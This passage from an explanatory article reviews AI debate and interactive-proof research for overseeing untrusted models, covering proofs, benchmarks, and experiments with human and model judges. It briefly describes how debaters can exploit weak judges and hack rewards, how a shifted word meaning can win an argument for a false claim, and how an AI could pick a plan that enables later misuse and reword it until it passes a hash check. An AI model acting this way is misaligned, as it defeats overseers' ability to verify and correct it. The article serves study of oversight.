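Training can also fall short of optimal play without hacking. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the debate breaks down after a few turns. He also said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work only on that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. A judge who never improves could have the same effect on debaters.

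There is some evidence that debate training can help even when it doesn't reach optimal play. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI's ratings. Neither result shows how far from optimal the debaters were.

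### Polynomial costs that nobody can pay

Buhl and colleagues require only that Bob need at most polynomially more computing power than Alice, which could still be more than anyone has. They also mention "bad constants or exponents" as a reason training might take too long to reach an equilibrium, even if it would eventually reach one.

Growth rates can also be a poor guide to which protocol takes fewer steps at a given task size. Suppose one protocol takes n² steps and another takes a million times n. The second grows more slowly, but the first takes fewer steps for every task with n below a million. In the rewinding experiments with handwritten digits, verification likewise saved time only for very large programs.

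Engineers can often reduce constant factors a lot once someone has found a protocol whose resource use grows slowly. Developers might also accept some overhead. Irving told 80,000 Hours that methods two to ten times slower might be practical if governments arranged a temporary pause in the race between AI companies. But some of these proofs involve factors much larger than ten.

### Questions that people's answers don't settle

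The proofs also assume that the answers to enough small questions determine the right answer to the large one. Buhl and colleagues make this explicit by imagining a process, far too large to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every branch. Debate is meant to reach the same conclusion with far less work, but it is a separate assumption that the conclusion is true.

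There are two reasons to doubt that debate will lead judges to the truth. People may know some truths only from experience with many examples, and no chain of arguments would then lead to them. More worryingly, there may be convincing arguments for false claims, for instance if a debater changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination was designed to catch such changes. Prover-estimator debate, which was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, doesn't catch them, and nobody has yet combined the two.

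According to AISI's agenda, the current theorems for prover-estimator debate allow any output when a problem has no perfect answer. The agenda suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness, so that the model at least gives its best guess. Under the proposed definition, a model is honest if no simple test that draws on the model's own knowledge can do much better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If such a test could pick out the wrong answers, the model had knowledge that its answers did not reflect. Researchers still have to turn this definition into a protocol.

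For matters of opinion, it isn't clear what to measure. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions, in which models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The questions had no right answers, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often the judges were right. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions of value from their safety case.

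Other tasks have too many good answers. There may be hundreds of sensible plans for a research project, and an AI could pick a sensible one that also creates an opportunity for later misuse. A debate about whether the plan is good wouldn't reveal this. AISI's agenda considers restricting the AI's choice, for example by accepting only plans whose hash has a certain value. But if the hash has to end in ten zero bits, the AI can reword its preferred plan about 1,000 times until a version meets the requirement.

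### Experiments in which a program checks the proof

Some of these problems disappear if the thing to be checked has an exact mathematical definition. A program can then do the judging, and it doesn't get tired or respond to flattery. More importantly, Shamir's protocol works again because the prover and verifier can translate the definition into polynomials, so a single untrusted AI is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

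Amit and colleagues used this approach to train "self-proving" models, which have to prove each answer to a fixed verification program. To see how this could work, suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30 is 6, and adds the numbers −2 and 3. The program checks that 6 divides both 42 and 30, and that

−2 × 42 + 3 × 30 = 6

Suppose a model claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30, and gives the numbers −2 and 3 as proof. A program checks that 6 divides both 42 and 30, and that 42 × (−2) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model gives a wrong answer, no pair of numbers will pass both checks. Poor training therefore can't make the program accept a false answer, but it can leave the model unable to prove a true one.

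This is a problem for current models. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can play the honest prover, using 100 cases drawn from 15 problems. In one problem, the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are different. The verifier picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was, as in the test with the two wines. The models could write and run programs, but they had a time limit.

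| | All 100 cases | The 40 cases with several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3 | 9.3 |

These are the average numbers of cases that two of OpenAI's models proved over three runs. The failures weren't always due to difficult mathematics. Shu and colleagues examined Sol's 16 failures on the 40 cases with several rounds and found that seven involved mistakes in following the protocol or using tools. In eight, Sol had found the right method but didn't complete the proof. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving enough time for the final answer, raised Terra's score on these 40 cases from 9 to 14. Expert advice on how to approach each case raised it to 22.

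All the claims in the benchmark were true, so it tested completeness. A judge who took a failed proof as evidence that a claim was false would often have been wrong. But the cases were harder than a random selection, because the researchers kept only those that at least one weaker model had failed. They also hadn't trained the models to use these protocols.

### Training the prover and the verifier together

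In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained neural networks as both provers and verifiers. They proved that finding a valid proof system amounts to finding an equilibrium in which the verifier keeps its worst-case error rate across inputs low, but training usually reduces the average error rate. If a prover can always fool the verifier on one input in 10,000, the average error rate is 0.01%, but the worst-case rate is 100%, so the verifier isn't sound.

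In the first experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels. With a single prover, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. A simple strategy that works is to choose a point in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. Verifiers too weak to solve the problem alone benefited most.

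Adding a second prover didn't improve the verifier's performance, whether the two provers debated each other or were questioned on the same side. In theory, a verifier can decide the same class of problems with debate as with a single prover, and a larger class with two separated provers. So the complexity class didn't predict which protocol the networks could learn to use. Hammond and Adam-Day think the extra prover made the simple strategy harder to learn. This result is direct evidence, though only from a toy problem, against assuming that training finds optimal play.

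In their second, more realistic experiment, GPT-4o discussed whether a Python program met a written description of its task, and the weaker GPT-4o mini decided. The researchers had inserted a bug into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, questioning one prover or two cooperating ones improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The other protocols, including debate, helped less.

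Part of this advantage probably came from a flaw in the training. The researchers trained the models only on conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which made the lone verifier even more inclined to reject programs. When they corrected for this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other methods changed little. The correction did reduce the number of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, especially with debate.

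These discussions were about a program, but the standard was a description in ordinary language. Nobody could translate that description into polynomials, so Shamir's theorem gives no guarantee here. The researchers knew which verdicts were right only because they had test cases, and an overseer often won't have a reliable set.

In a slightly earlier experiment, also from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes solutions easier for people to follow. They trained provers whose solutions a small verifier could check. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. But the prover sent only one message, a setup that Hammond and Adam-Day place at the level of NP, so the experiment didn't test the extra power of a conversation.

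### Experiments with fallible judges

Debate experiments with no exact verifier test whether judges behave as the proofs require. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped a weaker judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when it heard only the solver's defence. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism for itself.

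In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also became much less likely to check anything when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. This can't happen in the theorem, where the judge always checks the final step. With only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two explanations from general differences in ability. They also didn't train the models to debate, so their results provide no evidence about exploration hacking.

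Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can overcome people's existing beliefs. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, a clear improvement on where the judges started, but guessing between the two options would have given 50%. After the debate, another group answered a question about a related claim instead of the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant.

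If every judge had an independent 57.6% chance of being right about every claim, the majority of 101 judges would be right about 94% of the time. But judges could have the same average accuracy if almost all of them were right about some claims and almost all were wrong about others, and then a larger panel wouldn't help. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with a weighted vote. Panels of language models didn't improve significantly, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, but the reverse was true in more diverse panels.
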